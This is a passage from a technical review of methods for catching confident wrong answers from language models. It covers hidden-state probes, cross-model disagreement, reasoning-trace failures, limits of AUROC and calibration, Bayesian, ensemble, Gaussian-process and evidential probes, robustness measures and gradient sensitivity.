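Even that range overstates how well the probe works. Wang also trained a probe on an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, and it still reached 0.625 by picking up surface features of the text, so 0.625 is a better baseline than 0.5. A probe applied to the hidden state before the model began its answer scored 0.70 to 0.73 on confident answers, so much of the signal probably concerns the question rather than the particular answer.

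The probe's advantage over a classifier trained on all the output measures depended on the kind of mistake. Sometimes a model found the right figures in the filing but applied the wrong operation or made an arithmetic error. The probe separated these confident errors from confident right answers with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.74, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for the classifier. The gap was smaller when the model had left out a figure it needed, at 0.66 to 0.76 for the probe and 0.57 to 0.69 for the classifier.

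### Checking with a second model

Tan and colleagues' remedy is to have a second language model read the question and the first model's answer, and to train another probe on the second model's hidden states. The final score is a weighted average:

*p* = (1 − *λ*) × *p* from the first model's probe + *λ* × *p* from the second model's probe

With the weight *λ* chosen on a separate set of answers, the AUROC on self-consistent errors rose from 0.79 to 0.87 for Llama-3.1-8B. Gains across the four models and two question sets ranged from 0.015 to 0.08.

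The method works because models often make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of the cases where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. If the second model links the 1990 title with Glasgow, reading "York" should produce a hidden state unlike those for correct answers. Obeso and colleagues independently found that a probe can use a second model's hidden states. Their probes' AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower on text that a different model had written.

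Part of the gain comes from using a bigger model. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, the model's own probe scored 0.825. Adding a second model with 3 billion parameters raised this to 0.836 if it came from the same family and 0.845 if it was a Llama model. Adding Llama-3.1-70B raised it to 0.879. Adding Qwen2.5-72B raised it to 0.869, and the best *λ* was 1, which means ignoring the first model's hidden states. Anyone who can run a 70-billion-parameter checker could have asked it the question instead, although reading an answer takes less computation than writing one. The gains from small checkers are better evidence for the method, but they are only 0.01 to 0.02.

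It's also possible to compare models by their answers alone, which requires no access to hidden states. *Uncovering Confident Failures*, a workshop paper from 2025, measures disagreement among several models of similar size. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested the same idea on ten tasks. They calculate how similar a model's answers are to one another (self-similarity) and to other models' answers (cross-similarity), then define

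uncertainty within the model = 1 − self-similarity

disagreement between models = self-similarity − cross-similarity

total uncertainty = 1 − cross-similarity

Suppose one model always writes York, so its self-similarity is 1, and the others write different cities, giving a cross-similarity of 0.3. Uncertainty within the model is 0 and disagreement between models is 0.7, so total uncertainty, the sum of the two, is 0.7. This sum resembles the formula that splits entropy into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but it uses models from different companies in place of many versions of one model.

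The researchers took two answers from each of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and compared them with ten answers from a single model. Even among the 5% of answers with the lowest uncertainty within the model, the models disagreed significantly more on wrong answers than on right ones. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, total uncertainty raised the average AUROC by 0.15 over uncertainty within the model. For GPT-4o on a set of short factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70.

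Disagreement between models is a poor signal by itself for deciding which answers to withhold. It did worse than uncertainty within the model on seven of the ten tasks, while the sum of the two did best on all ten. Disagreement works best when a question has one right answer that models phrase in similar ways. Two good summaries of an article can differ a great deal, so disagreement about a summary is weak evidence of an error.

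The bigger worry is that models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, where two models that were both wrong would agree a third of the time by chance. It found substantial agreement, reaching 97% for a pair of closely related Llama models. Models agreed more if they had the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, so the method could become less useful as models improve.

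*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. A majority vote also counts weak and strong models equally, which probably explains part of its lower accuracy.

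These figures measure something different from the 9.6% that Tan and colleagues found, so the results need not conflict. Multiple-choice questions leave few ways to be wrong, whereas a free answer could name any city. The 9.6% also counts only cases in which the second model consistently repeated the same error. Disagreement is probably more useful for free answers than the multiple-choice results suggest, but none of these studies measures how often today's strongest models share errors in free answers.

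### Failures in long reasoning

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* sorts a probe's misses by type of failure. The study used the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, which write a long passage of reasoning, called a trace, before answering. Each model attempted 35,854 hard mathematics problems, most of them four times.

To classify the wrong traces, the researchers cut each one into steps of at least 400 tokens. They went back to the start and to roughly every second step, and had the model continue from there 8 or 16 times. The share of continuations that reached the right answer indicates whether the model could still have recovered. A trace counts as unrecoverable from a given step if the share is 10% or less there and at every later step they checked. This gives three types of failure:

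- A capability gap is unrecoverable from the start. These were 53% of the larger model's wrong traces.
- A PIT, the paper's label, is recoverable at first but becomes unrecoverable partway through. For example, the model finds a valid approach, makes a sign error and then builds on it. These were 38%.
- A near miss is still recoverable at the last step checked, but the trace ends in a wrong answer. These were 9%.

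The probe was a small neural network trained to predict from the hidden states of successive steps whether the final answer was right. On new problems with the larger model, it had a respectable AUROC of 0.81 and expected calibration error of 0.024. Yet at a threshold of 0.5 it missed 80% of capability gaps, 81% of PITs and 47% of near misses. Weighted by how common each type is, that is about 78% of all wrong traces.

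Good calibration and a high miss rate are compatible because only 17% of the larger model's traces were wrong. A calibrated probe's scores must then average about 0.17, and few of them will reach 0.5. An invented example with 1,000 answers shows the effect:

| Score | Answers | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| 0.30 | 350 | 105 | 245 |
| 0.05 | 600 | 30 | 570 |

This probe is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.78, but a threshold of 0.5 misses 135 of the 170 errors, or 79%. A threshold of 0.2 would miss only 18%, but it would also flag 260 right answers. The study's headline miss rates therefore depend heavily on the choice of threshold.

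The threshold doesn't explain the difference between types. In the larger model, a randomly chosen PIT had a lower *p* than a randomly chosen near miss 76% of the time. After the researchers controlled for trace length, answer position, problem difficulty and the best chance of success at the start, the probe was still 12.5 percentage points more likely to miss PITs than near misses in the larger model, and 3.7 points more likely in the smaller one. The probe did best when another attempt might have succeeded, which resembles the pattern for self-consistent errors.

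A second probe, trained on different labels, reversed the order, giving a PIT a lower *p* than a near miss only 40% of the time. The first probe's labels marked every step of a wrong trace as wrong, while the second probe's labels gave the share of continuations from each checked step that failed. With the second kind of label, the last checked step might be labeled 0.6 in a near miss but would be labeled 0.9 or more in a PIT, so training raises the scores of PITs relative to those of near misses.

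The labels are a plausible cause of the reversal, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. The two probes also differed in which steps they could read together, how much each step counted in training and how long training lasted. The second probe was slightly worse at telling right traces from wrong ones, with an AUROC about 0.025 lower. Still, training design affects which errors a probe misses, and a single AUROC for all errors would not show this difference.

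Much of the first probe's performance didn't require hidden states. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked, had an AUROC of 0.77 for the larger model. Finding the step where a trace went wrong was even harder. In the smaller model, a probe trained to find that step came within two steps of it in 46.3% of PITs, and a rule based only on the trace's length did so in 46.9%. The probes' performance may have been reduced by a technical flaw that affected about half of the traces, in which the hidden state recorded for the final step came from an earlier step.

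### What averages hide

AUROC averages over all the errors in a test, so good results on easy errors can hide failure on hard ones. In Tan and colleagues' test, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. If four-fifths of a model's errors were inconsistent, the combined AUROC would still look good at 0.80, even though the method did worse than guessing on the other fifth.

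Calibration can hide the same problem. Suppose a probe gives each of 500 answers a 0.05 chance of being wrong, and 25 of them are wrong. The probe is perfectly calibrated at that score, even if all 25 errors are among its 30 answers about cities of culture.

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on measures of uncertainty, that average scores are the wrong test for safety. They mainly criticize methods such as semantic entropy, which measure consistency rather than truth. They exempt probes trained on graded answers and want more researchers to use them, but their criticism of AUROC applies to probes too. They argue that a method with an AUROC of 0.80 has failed if it gives high confidence to the one false answer that someone acts on.

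Chen and colleagues borrow an alternative from research on privacy attacks that try to work out whose records a model trained on. An attack that identifies 0.1% of those people with near certainty is a serious breach, even if it does no better than guessing on everyone else. They propose limiting a detector to flagging fewer than 0.1% of right answers, then reporting the share of wrong answers it catches.

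The analogy is imperfect because the harm in a privacy attack comes from the cases the attacker identifies most confidently, while the harm with a probe comes from errors that get low scores. Testing a probe under a very strict limit on false alarms mostly measures how many errors get extremely high scores, and those are the obvious ones. Chen and colleagues also suggest calculating AUROC separately for the most and least confident answers, which fits the problem better. Wang's comparison of confident answers does much the same.

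There is a reasonable case for averages. One argument is that consistency measures already separate right from wrong answers well on standard tests, though Chen and colleagues reply that these measures fail on confident errors, where reliability matters most. A stronger argument is that many services answer thousands of low-stakes questions, and their operators care about the total number of errors. A probe that halves that total is useful even if it misses the hardest cases. Averages are also easier to estimate than performance at a strict false-alarm limit. In a test with 1,000 right answers, a limit of 0.1% allows at most one false alarm, so one or two unusual answers could decide the result.

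When one error can do serious damage, as with a drug dose, the miss rate among answers that look safe is more useful than an average. Wang calculated a similar rate for the financial questions, assuming that staff review the 20% of answers with the highest probe scores. The staff would still miss 60% of the confident errors from Qwen3-8B, 67% of those from Gemma-2-9B and 74% of those from Llama-3.1-8B.

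## How sure the probe is of its own score

Two answers with the same probe score can differ greatly in second-order uncertainty, the uncertainty about the score itself. Suppose a probe gives two answers a score of *p* = 0.10. The first answer's hidden state resembles those of a hundred or so training examples, about a tenth of which were wrong. The second answer's hidden state resembles almost nothing in the training set, and a probe trained on a different sample of questions might have scored it at 0.01 or at 0.90. Neither answer would reach a typical threshold, but the second is riskier to let through.

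### From uncertain weights to an uncertain score

An ordinary probe has a single set of weights. A Bayesian probe has a probability distribution over many possible sets. It starts from a prior, which describes how large the weights might plausibly be before any training, and the graded answers narrow this down to a posterior. A common simplification treats the posterior as a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the fitted weights *w*. Its covariance matrix, Σ, records how uncertain each weight is and how the uncertainties in different weights are related. (The constant *b* becomes one more weight if every hidden state gets an extra number fixed at 1.)

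The weighted sum *w*·*h* is the log-odds of an error, meaning the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). If the weights follow a Gaussian distribution, so do the log-odds, with

mean *m* = *w*·*h*

variance *v* = *h*ᵀΣ*h*

The second expression multiplies every pair of numbers in *h* by the matching entry in Σ and adds up the results. For example, an invented probe might read only two numbers, with fitted weights of −0.71 and −0.73. Training has determined the first weight well, with a variance of 0.01, but has left the second uncertain, with a variance of 1. A hidden state of (3, 0.1) gives *m* = −2.2 and *v* = 9 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.1. A hidden state of (0, 3) also gives *m* = −2.2, but it relies entirely on the uncertain weight, so *v* = 9.

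Both score sigmoid(−2.2) = 0.10. To take the uncertainty into account, we can average the sigmoid over all the possible log-odds. No exact formula exists, but Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, set out an approximation that dates from the early 1990s. The sigmoid has nearly the same shape as the cumulative curve of a Gaussian, once a factor of √(π/8) gives the two curves the same slope at zero. The average of that cumulative curve does have an exact formula, and converting back to a sigmoid gives

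averaged score ≈ sigmoid(*m* / √(1 + π*v*/8))

A Gaussian variable has a 95% chance of lying below its mean plus 1.645 standard deviations, so the one-sided 95% upper bound on the score is sigmoid(*m* + 1.645√*v*).

| | Well-supported answer | Poorly supported answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-odds, *m* | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Variance, *v* | 0.1 | 9 |
| Plain score | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Averaged score | 0.10 | 0.26 |
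| 95% upper bound | 0.16 | 0.94 |

The averaged score rises because a low score can rise further than it can fall. When *v* is 9, the log-odds have a standard deviation of 3. One standard deviation below the mean gives a score of 0.01, and one above gives 0.69.

### Averaging and the threshold

At a threshold of 0.5, the averaged probe flags the same answers as the plain one, so it misses the same errors. The formula divides the log-odds *m* by a number that is at least 1, which can bring *m* closer to zero but can't change its sign. A score below 0.5 therefore stays below 0.5, as Kristiadi and colleagues prove.

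With a threshold below 0.5, averaging can add flags but never remove them, because it only raises scores that are below 0.5. A threshold of 0.2 would catch the poorly supported answer, whose averaged score is 0.26. Another option is to keep the threshold at 0.5 and flag an answer when the upper bound on its score reaches it, which happens when there is at least a 5% chance that the answer's true log-odds are positive. This rule flags the poorly supported answer, whose upper bound is 0.94, but not the well-supported one.

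Both rules add false alarms. If the averaged score is accurate, 26 of every 100 answers like the poorly supported one are wrong. The upper-bound rule flags all 100, so it catches the 26 errors but also raises 74 false alarms.

Lowering the threshold on the plain score would also catch more errors, so a fair test would let both rules flag the same number of answers and compare how many errors each misses. The variance is useful only if answers with the same plain score are wrong more often when *v* is large. This is easy to check with graded answers by sorting those that score about 0.10 by *v* and seeing whether the error rate rises towards 26% as *v* increases.

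### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation is the most direct way to get Σ. It takes an already trained probe and measures how sharply the fit to the training data gets worse as the weights move away from their best values. If a small change makes the fit much worse, the data have determined the weights well and the variance is small. For logistic regression, the calculation is

Σ = [sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)*h*ᵢ*h*ᵢᵀ over the training answers + I/σ₀²]⁻¹

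Here *h*ᵢ and *p*ᵢ are the hidden state and score of training answer *i*, σ₀² is the variance of the prior, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For example, suppose a probe reads a single number, which is 1 for every relevant answer, each of those answers scores 0.10, and the prior variance is 9. Each relevant training answer then adds 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to 1/*v*. With no relevant training answers, *v* is 9. Ten of them reduce it to 1.0, and 110 reduce it to 0.1.

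The grades affect the variance *v* only through the fitted scores. Much like a distance from the training data, *v* mainly measures how much training data lies in the direction of the new hidden state. A rule based on *v* therefore can't catch an error whose hidden state looks like those of many correct answers.

The prior matters because the training data may not constrain all of the probe's weights. A probe on Llama-2-7B has 4,097 weights, including the constant. With only 3,000 training answers, the data don't constrain the weights in at least 1,097 directions, and the variance in those directions is σ₀². The usual penalty on large weights is equivalent to a Gaussian prior, and a stronger penalty means a smaller σ₀². Lee and colleagues found that a strong penalty gives a better AUROC, but a strong penalty also shrinks *v* and pulls every upper bound towards the plain score. σ₀² can instead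 be chosen separately after training. Kristiadi and colleagues note that this is common practice, but they warn that a large value also lowers confidence on familiar inputs, where the classifier had good reason to be confident.

They were mainly interested in inputs far from the training data. If the poorly supported hidden state were 100 times as long, *m* would be −220 and the plain score would be practically 0. But *v* would grow by a factor of 10,000, and the averaged score would be 0.24. As an input is scaled up, its averaged score approaches a limit that depends on the weights and Σ. This holds even if only the last layer of a network is Bayesian, which is essentially the case for a linear probe on a frozen language model. It's less clear how much this helps with unfamiliar questions, which may change the direction of a hidden state more than its length.

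Kristiadi and colleagues tested the method on a toy dataset and on standard neural networks, but not on predicting whether a language model's answers are correct, so their results don't show whether it would reduce misses. In language models, researchers have mostly applied the same idea to the model rather than to a probe. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), which surveys such work, explains that a posterior over billions of parameters is impractical, so researchers either train several adapters, which are small sets of added weights, or fit a posterior over one. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) describes a Laplace version that produces a Gaussian over the model's logits, with a variance of the same form as *h*ᵀΣ*h*. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025) approximates a posterior with less computation by adding noise to the language model's parameters.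 All of these methods measure the language model's uncertainty, but a probe can be badly undertrained even when the language model is not.

### Ensembles of probes

An ensemble of probes avoids the matrix calculation. Each probe is fitted to a bootstrap sample, a training set of the same size as the original, drawn from it at random with repeats allowed. On average, a bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the original examples. With 100 probes, the spread of their log-odds for a new answer estimates √*v*. This takes little compute, since each extra probe adds only one more weighted sum.

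In *HalluTracer*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) used bootstrapped probes to predict errors before a model begins its answer. They read the outputs of the attention heads at the last token of the prompt. For each bootstrap sample and layer, they fitted a probe to every head and kept the probe with the highest AUROC on the training data. They then averaged the log-odds over the bootstrap samples, and then over all the layers.

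Averaging over layers beat the best single layer in all 18 combinations of six models and three collections of true and false statements, by 0.006 to 0.052 in AUROC. A more elaborate method that learned how much weight to give each layer did no better on average. When Guo and colleagues cut its training data to a sixteenth, it fell behind the simple average in every case, by up to 0.092. They also had the six models answer questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The method reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.81 on these answers and beat the competing methods on five of the six models, but in three of those five cases the lead was smaller than the standard deviation between test folds.

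Guo and colleagues tested an ensemble of probes on answer correctness, but their test gives little evidence about how sure a probe is of its own score, because they used the probes' average and discarded their disagreement. The single-layer comparison used the same bootstrapped probes, so the gains came from using more layers rather than from resampling. They report no miss rates.

Ensembles can also agree where second-order uncertainty should be largest. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights learns weights that are a linear combination of the training hidden states. If a new hidden state is at right angles to all of them, the weighted sum is zero for every probe in the ensemble. The probes then agree, apart from small differences in the constant *b*, even though none of them has any relevant data. The Laplace approximation instead gives this hidden state the full variance of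 the prior.

### Dropout at test time

Dropout randomly sets some of a network's internal numbers to zero during training, which makes the network less likely to rely too heavily on any one of them. It is normally turned off after training. If it is left on, repeated runs on the same input give different scores, and the spread of those scores can be used to measure uncertainty.

Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, tested dropout averaging on DeBERTa, a text classifier that reads the question, the supporting material and the response rather than a language model's hidden states. They used 4,500 examples from HaluEval, a benchmark in which ChatGPT was prompted to write the false responses. Averaging 20 runs with dropout on raised accuracy from 91.3% to 93.2%, but AUROC only from 0.977 to 0.978. For accuracy to change, some scores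 must have crossed 0.5, which Kristiadi and colleagues point out can happen with dropout but not with their Gaussian method.

Misses may have increased. Chundru and Biswas don't report a miss rate, but they do report F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct. If half of the test responses were false, as in HaluEval as a whole, their accuracy and F1 imply that the miss rate rose from about 6% to 8%, while false alarms fell from about 11% to 5%. This is only a hint, because the figures are rounded and some of the paper's results for individual tasks don't fit an even split.

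They also gave a second classifier the spread of the 20 scores, the ordinary score, the average score and a measure of how similar the response was to its source. AUROC fell to 0.960. They blame the similarity measure, which by itself was worse than guessing, so the experiment doesn't show whether the spread was useful.

Dropout is a poor way to estimate a linear probe's uncertainty. If each number in the hidden state has a chance *q* of being set to zero, and the rest are scaled up to compensate, the variance of the log-odds is *q*/(1 − *q*) times the sum of (*wᵢhᵢ*)², where *wᵢ* are the weights and *hᵢ* are the numbers in the hidden state. This formula doesn't include the size of the training set. Directions with no training data have weights near zero, so they add almost no variance, a problem that ensembles share.

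### Gaussian process probes

*Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) presents a probe designed to separate weak evidence from mixed evidence. The paper illustrates the difference with olives. About 60% of people say that an olive is a fruit, and more examples of fruit would not settle the matter, because the category is fuzzy. But suppose someone sees an olive in a martini glass and learns that it is a "blicket". They may be unsure whether an olive on a tree is also a blicket only because they have seen just one example.

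A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. In this probe the input is a hidden state, and the output is the probability that a label is positive. (For a reliability probe, a positive label would mean a wrong answer.) The construction has four steps:

- Before seeing any examples, the probability at each hidden state follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions over the numbers from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues used Beta(0.1, 0.1), which puts most of the weight near 0 or 1.
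- A positive example adds a fixed strength to the first number and a negative example adds it to the second. With a strength of 5, one positive example gives Beta(5.1, 0.1), whose average is 0.98.
- The two numbers in the Beta distribution correspond to two hidden quantities whose logarithms are approximately Gaussian. The probe models each logarithm with its own Gaussian process, so it can be updated with an exact formula instead of repeated simulation.
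- A similarity function determines how far each example's influence spreads. It is based on the angle between two hidden states, which makes the method equivalent to a distribution over the weights of a linear probe, with the hidden states scaled to a standard length.

A positive and a negative example at the same point give roughly Beta(5.1, 5.1). This has the same average as Beta(0.1, 0.1), 0.5, but a standard deviation of 0.15 instead of 0.46. The probe reports the average as its "judged probability". It also reports "episteme", which is higher when the distribution is more concentrated, and "alea", which is higher when the labels are inherently mixed. Alea reaches 0.69 for a coin flip.

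For the olive as a fruit, the judged probability was 57%, with an episteme of 2.3 and an alea of 0.63. For the olive on the tree as a blicket, it was 91%, but with an episteme of only 0.49. A rule that used the judged probability alone would treat the second result as nearly certain, which is why the episteme is also needed. The prior's preference for extreme probabilities is a weakness, since a single similar example was enough to push the score above 0.9.

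Wang and colleagues ran their main tests on computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, using small image networks. The Gaussian process probe needed as few as 10 examples to recognise colours, and it matched ordinary linear probes on AUROC. They then made the labels less reliable by changing a set share of the positive ones to negative, and compared the probe with an ensemble of 100 bootstrapped linear probes. The Gaussian process probe's judged probabilities were closer to the true proportions at every training size. When the true probability was 0.5, the ensemble gave extreme scores with eight or more examples. It was also more certain with two examples than with a larger number, so its certainty is not a sensible measure of knowledge.

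Another experiment tested whether low episteme could identify unfamiliar inputs. The probe did about as well as the best existing methods on the shapes and on ten tasks built from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. But the unfamiliar inputs were images of random noise, which look nothing like photographs. A question about an obscure cultural award probably differs much less from ordinary trivia. All of these experiments used images, so there's no evidence yet that the method reduces misses on a language model's answers.

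### Training a probe to report its own uncertainty

Evidential methods train a network to output the whole distribution in one step. For right and wrong answers, the network would output the two numbers that define a Beta distribution. (With more than two outcomes, it would use a Dirichlet distribution instead.) Beta(1, 9) and Beta(10, 90) both give an average score of 0.10, but their 95% upper bounds are 0.28 and 0.15. The total of the two numbers, 10 or 100, represents the amount of evidence.

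Recent work on language models applies this idea to a model's outputs rather than to a probe for wrong answers. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) treats the highest logits as evidence for the next token, which is how Zhou and colleagues chose the tokens their probe reads. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trains a model with a Dirichlet output to imitate a teacher model's predictions on classification tasks. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) has a second model reproduce the first model's answer and takes the evidence from the second model's logits. In its main example, a wrong answer has low aleatoric but high epistemic uncertainty, so measuring only aleatoric uncertainty would miss the error.

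An evidential reliability probe would be easy to build, but the grades used to train it don't determine how much evidence it should report. Each grade is either right or wrong, and Beta(1, 9) and Beta(10, 90) both give a 0.10 chance of a wrong answer. If the training penalty depends only on the average score, it is the same for both. If training instead averages the penalty over the whole distribution, any spread increases it, so the probe does best by reporting no uncertainty about its score.

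Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that these methods' measures of epistemic uncertainty are relative rather than absolute. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) explains that a term added to the training loss can keep the distribution over probabilities from collapsing to a point, but the result may not match the uncertainty that the training data justify. According to *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), no training loss seems to reward faithful second-order uncertainty (uncertainty about the probabilities themselves) in the way that ordinary losses reward faithful probabilities, and learning it requires a prior.

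Laplace and Gaussian process probes have an explicit prior, so their upper bounds are only as good as that prior. Conformal prediction instead sets its limits from errors on held-out answers. Even if people can't take an upper bound of, say, 0.94 literally, comparing the bounds of different answers could still help them decide which low-scored answers to check first.

### Bayesian models of the layers

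Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, use Bayesian linear models differently. Their method, the Bayesian Linear Lens, uses the hidden state at one layer to predict how each number in it will change by the next layer. They fit one set of models to questions the language model answered correctly and another to questions it got wrong. For a new answer, they calculate how probable the observed changes are under each set. A better fit to the "wrong" models counts as evidence of an error. A final classifier combines some of these comparisons into one score.

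This method measures uncertainty about how one layer follows from another. Each prediction has a variance of *h*ᵀΣ*h* plus a noise term, which looks like the formula for a Bayesian probe, but the method uses it to judge whether a change between layers is surprising. The final classifier has a single set of weights, so its score could be 0.10 with or without much relevant training data, and the output would not show which.

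To test whether the method can predict correctness, Dakhmouche and colleagues trained it on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice questions and evaluated it on about 14,000 from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The table gives AUROC. The last column shows the best of six Bayesian versions, and the column before it shows the same kind of classifier applied directly to the hidden states.

| Model | Output confidence | Hidden states | Best Bayesian version |
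|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8089 | 0.8112 | 0.8119 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6498 | 0.8289 | 0.8291 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.7905 | 0.7947 | 0.7956 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.7430 | 0.7694 | 0.7700 |

The Bayesian step adds less than 0.001 in every row, which is within the variation between test folds. Nearly all of the improvement over output confidence comes from using hidden states. On open trivia questions, Dakhmouche and colleagues report a much clearer success, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90 compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for semantic entropy. But they used an ordinary probe there, without the Bayesian models, to save computation. They don't report miss rates for either test.

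### How much change a verdict can survive

All of these methods try to estimate uncertainty. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, instead ask how far a classifier's model could be altered before its verdict on a particular case would flip. They argue that the amount of uncertainty is often impossible to know. If new questions differ from the training questions, nobody can measure the difference without graded answers to the new ones. The size of the change that a verdict can withstand depends only on the classifier, so it can still be calculated, but it can't show whether the real change is larger.

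Their method needs a classifier that models how common each combination of features is, as well as which class it belongs to. One version mixes a small share, ε, of any other distribution into the classifier's own, and finds the smallest ε that could change the verdict. The most damaging addition puts all of its weight on the rival class with exactly the same features. This leads to the formula

robustness = Δ / (1 + Δ)

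where Δ is the probability of the features together with the predicted class, minus the probability of the features together with the closest rival.

Suppose a classifier gives an answer a 90% chance of being right. If the answer's features occur in 10% of all cases, the probability of seeing them with a right answer is 0.09 and with a wrong answer 0.01. The difference, Δ, is 0.08, and the robustness is 7.4%. If the features occur in only 0.1% of cases, Δ is 0.0008 and the robustness is 0.08%. The classifier's score is 90% in both cases, but a change about 90 times smaller can overturn its verdict in the rare one. Another version of the measure alters the classifier's individual parameters instead of the whole distribution, and it requires a numerical search because it has no simple formula.

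Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, compared both versions with six uncertainty measures, three of which used ensembles of ten classifiers, on 14 public datasets about subjects such as credit, heart disease and exam results. For each measure, they first rejected the predictions it rated least reliable and tracked the accuracy of the rest, as in the prediction-rejection ratio. With naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as independent within each class, the version that alters individual parameters was the best measure on 6 datasets. With a more flexible classifier based on decision trees, it was best on 7. When they cut the naive Bayes training sets to 50 examples and corrupted a fifth of the feature values, it was best on 9.

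The version that alters the whole distribution did much worse by itself, but worked well when combined with an uncertainty measure. For naive Bayes, Detavernier and De Bock took a weighted average of each case's ranks on the two measures, with weights chosen on the training data. The combined ranking beat both components on 8 of the 14 datasets. The same procedure with the stronger version beat both components on only 4, and on another 5 it put all the weight on the uncertainty measure.

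These were small datasets with a few dozen features at most, each taking a limited set of values. A hidden state has thousands of continuous numbers, and logistic regression doesn't model how common each hidden state is, so the method can't be applied directly to an ordinary probe. Detavernier and De Bock did not test it on language models, and it is unknown whether it would catch errors that a probe misses.

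The natural equivalent for a linear probe is the smallest change in its weights that would bring the log-odds to zero. That change is |*m*|/√*v* standard deviations of the posterior, which is 7.0 for the well-supported answer at the start of this section and 0.73 for the poorly supported one. The upper-bound rule at a threshold of 0.5 flags a low-scored answer exactly when this number is below 1.645, so for a linear probe with a Gaussian posterior, robustness and second-order uncertainty lead to the same flags.

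## Measuring sensitivity with gradients and small perturbations

Even a probe with well-determined weights can give a score that is sensitive to small changes in the prompt, because any such change alters the hidden state that the probe reads. Rewording the question several times and running the model on each version tests this sensitivity directly, but a gradient can estimate it from the original prompt alone.

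A gradient is the rate at which an output changes with its input. If raising an input by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03, the gradient is 3. With many inputs, the gradient is a list with one rate for each. Its norm is the square root of the sum of the squared rates, which equals the rate of change in the direction where the output rises fastest. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, computes the whole list in one pass from the output back to the inputs.

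### Three different gradients

Work on detecting errors involves at least three gradients, which are easy to confuse:

- The gradient of the probe's score with respect to the hidden state measures how *p* would change if the numbers the probe reads were different.
- The gradient of the score with respect to the prompt's embeddings measures how *p* would change if the prompt were slightly different. (Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer.)
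- The gradient of the language model's prediction with respect to its weights measures how the prediction would change if training had produced a slightly different model.

For a linear probe, the hidden-state gradient adds nothing. Differentiating *p* = sigmoid(*w*·*h* + *b*) gives

gradient of *p* with respect to *h* = *p*(1 − *p*)*w*

For a logistic probe with weights *w* and score *p*, the gradient of the score with respect to the activations is *p*(1 − *p*)*w*. The weights are the same for every answer, so the gradient's norm depends only on *p*. It is 0.16 times the length of *w* when *p* is 0.2 or 0.8, and highest when *p* is 0.5. Sorting answers by this norm is therefore the same as sorting them by how close their scores are to 0.5. Using the log-odds doesn't help, since their gradient is *w* for every answer.

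A neural-network probe can have different gradients for answers with the same score, and training can control how it reacts to a perturbation. *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) describes probes trained so that their confidence in an answer falls steadily as the perturbation grows. On trivia questions, the average *p* rose smoothly from 0.20 to 0.50 for Qwen-3-4B and from 0.31 to 0.52 for Llama-3-8B, while the scores of ordinary probes varied erratically. The training evidently worked as intended, but a smooth response to noise doesn't by itself mean fewer misses.

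### From the prompt to the score

The embedding gradient can differ between two answers with the same *p*, because it runs back through the language model. Let *J* be the derivative of the hidden state with respect to the embeddings. It is a table of rates, with a row for every number in the hidden state and a column for every number in the embeddings. By the chain rule, the gradient of the log-odds is *J*ᵀ*w*. A small perturbation δ therefore changes the log-odds by about (*J*ᵀ*w*)·δ, which can't be larger than the product of the two lengths:

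change in log-odds ≤ about ‖*J*ᵀ*w*‖ × ‖δ‖

Suppose two answers both have a score of 0.2, which is a log-odds of −1.39, and the perturbation has size 0.3. If the gradient norm is 0.5, the log-odds can rise by about 0.15, which raises the score to 0.23. If the norm is 5, the log-odds can rise by about 1.5, which raises the score to 0.53. If both answers are wrong, a threshold of 0.5 misses them, but a slightly different prompt might have raised the second answer's score enough to flag it.

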